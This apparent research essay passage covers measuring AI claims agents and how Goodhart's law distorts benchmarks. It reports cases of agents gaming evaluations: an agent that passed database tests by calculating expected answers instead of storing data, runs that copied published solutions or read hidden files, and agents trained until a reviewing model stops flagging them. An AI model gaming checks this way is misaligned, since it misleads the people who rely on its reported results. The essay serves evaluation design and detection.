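Correct recommendations may still not save staff any work, so the second stage tests agents on incoming claims. Each insurer uses the agents whose serious errors in the first stage stayed below a limit it had set beforehand. It assigns claims to these agents at random within each team, so that no agent gets only the easy claims or the best staff. Qualified professionals still decide every denial. The insurers record the staff time per correctly settled claim and the share of decisions overturned on appeal within six months. Distinguishing a 4% overturn rate from a 6% rate takes about 1,900 claims per agent.

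If only five of the eight agents at each insurer pass the limit, the second stage adds only 6 × (5 − 3) = 12 to Fisher's formula, too little to validate the suite. The second stage can still show whether the agents that recommended well in the first stage also save time and avoid appeals. If they do, later studies could rely on first-stage results, which arrive sooner and put no patient at risk. The insurers should keep full logs of both stages, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend for evaluations in general, because a log can show whether a high-scoring agent failed at work because it judged poorly or because it couldn't open the insurer's files.

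#### What would count as failure

Before anyone sees an outcome, the insurers should publish the index they will test and the result that would count against it. They might agree to use the suite to choose claims agents only if the interval from the first stage lies entirely above 0.3.

The suite should also predict better than a plain completion rate, which is easier to measure. Suppose the completion rate alone correlates with correct decisions at 0.5, and adding the index raises the correlation to 0.6. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability takes about 50 agents, so the study with 48 agents would be about large enough. If the index added nothing, the insurers could drop it and keep the completion rate.

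The insurers should then repeat the first stage with the next generation of models, using the same index and weights. If the correlation held, they could use the suite on new claims agents without waiting months for appeals. They would still need separate studies for the agents in their call centres and software teams, with outcomes that suit that work.

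## What happens when agents are built to score well

Suppose the six insurers run their study and find that the suite's index correlates at 0.7 with correct decisions. That result describes agents whose vendors had promised not to change them. Once insurers choose agents by the index, vendors have a reason to train on similar tasks, release whichever version scores best and look for weaknesses in the scoring. A year later, the agents on sale may score higher than any in the study, and the correlation may not hold for them.

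The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four versions of it:

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
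- Extremal: very high scores lie in a range where the usual link between score and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: other people with their own aims respond to the measure, as in the story of villagers who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

When a developer builds an agent to score well, the score can rise through selection on noise, a shift of effort towards what the index measures, or exploitation of the scoring itself. These often occur together, but the damage they do differs a good deal.

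### Selection on a noisy score

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score is the goal (here, ability) plus random error. A top-scoring agent probably has both high ability and good luck. If score and ability follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, an agent that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected ability r × z standard deviations above average.

The CLEAR study found correlations of 0.41 and 0.83 with experts' ratings. If those were correlations with true ability, an agent scoring 2 standard deviations above average on the index would have an expected ability 0.82 or 1.66 standard deviations above average, respectively. Choosing agents by score would help a buyer in both cases, but the expected advantage in ability would be smaller than the advantage in score.

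*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a buyer can use Bayesian statistics to shrink each score towards the average according to how noisy it is. The correction matters when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one agent scores 2 standard deviations above average on a short test that has a correlation of 0.41 with ability, and another scores 1.2 above average on a long test that has a correlation of 0.83. The second agent is the better choice, because its expected ability is 1.00 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.82 for the first.

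Selecting agents by their score works only while very large gaps between the measure and the goal are rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy selection depends on how often extreme gaps occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the measure does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

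Suppose 1,000 agents score 70% on average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another ten score 98% because their training data contained the answers. Only about one in 4,000 ordinary agents would reach 98%, so the top ten will be almost entirely agents that had the answers. A buyer who chooses from the top ten will do no better than choosing at random if those agents are of average ability, and worse if their developers were careless in other ways too.

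### Effort moves to what the index measures

Developers also decide what to improve. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

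The same can happen to a claims agent. Suppose its vendor puts x units of effort into correct decisions and y units into explaining denials to patients, and the agent's value to the insurer is √x + √y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on either task adds less value than the one before. The vendor has 10 units to divide between the two tasks, and the index measures only √x.

| x | y | Index (√x) | Value (√x + √y) | Change in index | Change in value |
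|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | | |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 | +10% | −0.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 | +26% | −5% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | +41% | −29% |

The first gains on the index barely reduce the value, so the insurer may not notice the shift toward x until it has gone far. Growing budgets can also hide the shift. If a vendor doubles its effort to 20 units and spends them all on x, the index doubles while the value stays at 4.47.

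Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured part is essential, meaning the work is worthless without it. The best contract in their model is then a fixed wage that doesn't depend on the measure, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They assume that attention can move freely between tasks and that people do some work without any incentive. In the example, explanations aren't essential in this sense, because an agent that gives none is still worth 3.16.

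Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when an AI system keeps optimising an objective that omits part of what people care about. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do great harm.
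- The objective never changes, and the system eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Under these conditions, people's total utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a utility of 17.6. If the system raises revenue and engagement together, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. Utility falls no further because none of the four can go below zero in this version. The theorem's unlimited loss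 requires a much lower floor.

The example shows how a suite can guide development well at first and badly later, even though the suite hasn't changed. The theorem doesn't predict what will happen to any particular product, because vendors stop training long before the limit and lose customers if the qualities the suite omits collapse.

### Evidence from coding and research agents

Coding agents show how far an easily counted action can differ from the result people want. *Confident and Wrong* (Aman Mehta, 2026; not the Mehta who proposed CLEAR) compares how often each of four models submitted a fix with how often its fix passed the project's tests. Each model ran five times on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

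| Model | Submitted a fix | Fix passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |

A developer who rewarded submissions would prefer Llama 4 to Gemini, even though Gemini solves nearly three times as much. The paper gives more attention to GPT-5 and Gemini, whose order also reverses between submissions and passes, but their pass rates are too close for a firm ranking (95% intervals of 36% to 52% for GPT-5 and 42% to 56% for Gemini). On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed, so anyone who monitored only submissions would have seen a perfectly consistent agent on those tasks.

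In another experiment, Aman Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the bug report. All four models edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. These rates may differ elsewhere, because the report invited the agents to act and the experiment covered only ten tasks. Mehta did not train the agents on submission counts, so the study shows what such a metric would reward but not how much worse the habit would get with training.

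People behave in a similar way. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) uses code from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, to study how contestants put too much effort into mechanical work that raises the visible score and too little into the creative work the organisers want.

AI development as a whole also shows signs of a shift. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks to its measurements and found models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, where a computer can check the result. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, first author of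 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The multitask model predicts this if developers put their effort into tasks where performance is easy to measure. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. But open-ended work may be harder in itself, or developers may be spending heavily on it without a good training signal. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how much effort went into each kind of task.

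### Exploiting the scoring

A teacher who drills basic skills at least improves those skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to pupils, which raised scores without teaching anything. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) gives an AI example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed every test but no longer stored data. The test data followed a pattern, so the agent calculated the expected answers instead.

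Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for misleading scores in 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. Their tool, HackDetect, uses a language model to examine each run's records. It counts a score as misleading only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the shortcut affected the result, and the result earned credit. The shortcuts included finding published answers, reading files that evaluators meant to hide, and working out how the tasks were generated. Some runs earned credit for invalid work without any strategy by the agent, because the success check was flawed.

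The published counts add up to 431 misleading runs, or 18%, very unevenly spread.

| Runs audited | Number | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (scientific research problems) | 494 | 331 (67%) |
| AutoLab (includes designing sorting methods) | 36 | 24 (67%) |
| Five sets of runs preselected as suspicious | 478 | 55 (12%) |
| Four other sets with at least one case | 557 | 21 (4%) |
| Five sets with no cases | 820 | 0 |

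The 18% rate does not represent agent benchmarks in general, because more than three quarters of the cases come from Frontier Science. The rate in all the other runs is 5%. The Frontier Science figure also covers only successful runs, and the 331 cases are 34% of all 960 attempts. In most of those cases, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. That skill is useful in a research assistant, but it makes the score a misleading measure of how well the agent can derive results itself.

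Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 53 Frontier Science runs that they had labelled by hand. It flagged 31 runs, and 29 of them were copying, a precision of 0.94. It missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions, a recall of 0.76. HackDetect flagged 58% of this sample, compared with 72% flagged by hand, so the 67% for the full set is more likely too low than too high.

HackDetect also flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber real cases on any benchmark where shortcuts are rare. The 820 runs with no flags suggest that it makes far fewer false alarms on other benchmarks. On one of them, it agreed with all 21 human labels.

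The paper also measures how much a shortcut raised the score in the five cases that had a comparison score without the shortcut. The increases ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase came from an empty submission that received full credit. One of the five cases was a probe that the researchers had built, and two came from another team's report, so the range describes known failures and can't be used to estimate typical inflation.

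On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, a difference of 0.447. Shao and colleagues attribute this difference to access to the answer, but runs that found the paper may have differed from the rest in other ways. Rerunning the same agents without access to the paper would give a cleaner estimate.

### What each remedy leaves open

#### Hidden and rotating tasks

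If vendors never see the test claims, their agents can't memorise the answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released only about 20% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of questions that people find easy. But Shao and colleagues warn that new tasks can keep the same shortcut as the old ones, for example if the same predictable program generates both. Hiding the claims also doesn't improve qualities that the scoring ignores, such as clear explanations.

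Even with a hidden test, the top-scoring version of an agent may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of an agent to a hidden test of 100 claims, and each version's true success rate is 84%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 91% on average. The inflation is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same claims. The organisers can limit the number of submissions or retest the winner on new claims.

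#### Log review

Records of a run can reveal shortcuts that don't show in the final score, as well as qualities that nobody scored. In τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to let simulated customers persuade it to break the airline's policy.

The same review found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, and excluding them raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Although the reviewers checked each task by hand, they began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

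Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where an unexpected shortcut may not exist. This is their reply to people who say that a success achieved through such a shortcut should count because finding it shows ability. Detecting shortcuts is also difficult in practice because language models have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes, as HackDetect did. If a developer then trains agents until the reviewing model stops flagging them, the agents may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding shortcuts.

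#### Metrics kept out of training

The insurer could rate the clarity of denial letters without telling vendors, and use the ratings only as a check. A metric that no vendor trains on keeps whatever validity it had. But a vendor that loses a contract over its letters will work out that letters matter. A developer can also keep a metric out of training but use it to choose which version to release, which brings back selection on noise.

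Another option is to change the metrics regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can keep rising if the objective always counts the attributes that currently matter most. They assume that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. People also have to measure neglected attributes at least occasionally to notice when one has become important.

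#### More metrics

If the index in the claims example also counted √y with equal weight, the vendor would again do best by splitting its effort evenly. Including √y would help even if the weights were wrong. If the index gave √x twice the weight it deserves, the vendor would set x to 8 and y to 2, and value would fall by 5% instead of 29%.

A very noisy metric helps less, because a developer may not invest in an improvement that might never appear in the score. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to benchmarks and derive the best weight for a single metric:

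weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability is how much the score rises for a given expense, and risk aversion is how much the developer dislikes uncertain results. If risk aversion times noise is three times the improvability, the metric should get only a quarter of the weight its value would suggest. So an important quality can still get little weight because nobody measures it well.

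Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that metrics cover a smaller share of what needs checking as agents get more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. Suppose a fifth of all pairs interact and evaluators build one check per tool. With 10 tools, they cover 10 of 19 qualities, or 53%. With 50 tools, they cover 50 of 295, or 17%.

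This count probably exaggerates the problem, because one check of the final result can cover many interactions. If the right decision reaches the claims system, the insurer doesn't need a separate test of how the file reader works with the calculator. But the insurer can't tell from a correct decision whether the agent opened a medical file it wasn't allowed to see.

#### Weaker incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest rewarding the measured task less strongly when it competes with an unmeasured one. The insurer could require a minimum score and ignore anything above it. If the minimum were 2.5 on the example's index, the vendor would need 6.25 units of effort for x, and value would fall by only 0.8%, provided the vendor spent its remaining effort on explanations. The insurer can encourage this by renewing the contract only if patients understand the letters.

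They also suggest putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. An agent could decide routine claims under a strong incentive for accuracy, while staff write the denial letters. This protects the quality of the letters, but the insurer saves less staff time than it hoped.

### When training for a benchmark builds real ability

Developers can reply that an agent trained to pass a good test may learn what the test covers, as a student learns some mathematics by practising on old exam papers. Results in mathematics and programming support this argument. Developers have long trained models on problems with checkable answers, and Kelly and colleagues cite gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with AI's help. Because the Navier–Stokes problem is open, copied answers can't explain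 that progress.

Such results show real ability in the areas that developers measured. An experiment could help show whether training for a particular benchmark also produces real ability. A developer would train two versions of one model, one with tasks like those in the benchmark and one without, and an outside team would compare them. If the first version scores higher on the benchmark, comparing the two versions' other results should show why.

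| Reason for the higher score | Fresh tasks from another team | Same benchmark with shortcuts closed | Qualities outside the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ability | higher | higher | the same or higher |
| Lucky selection | most of the lead disappears | some of the lead may remain | the same |
| Effort moved to the index | higher | higher | lower |
| Exploited scoring | the same | the same | the same |

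Several causes can operate at once, so the size of each difference matters. Suppose training raises the success rate from 70% to 85% on the benchmark and from 70% to 80% on equally difficult fresh tasks, so that two thirds of the gain carries over. With 400 tasks in each set, the 5-point gap between the final scores has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it could be due to chance. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability takes about 900 tasks in each set.

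Testing on fresh tasks can't distinguish real gains in ability from effort shifted toward what the metrics measure, because both raise the score. To tell them apart, the insurer would also need people to rate a sample of denial letters from each version of the agent, without knowing which version wrote them.
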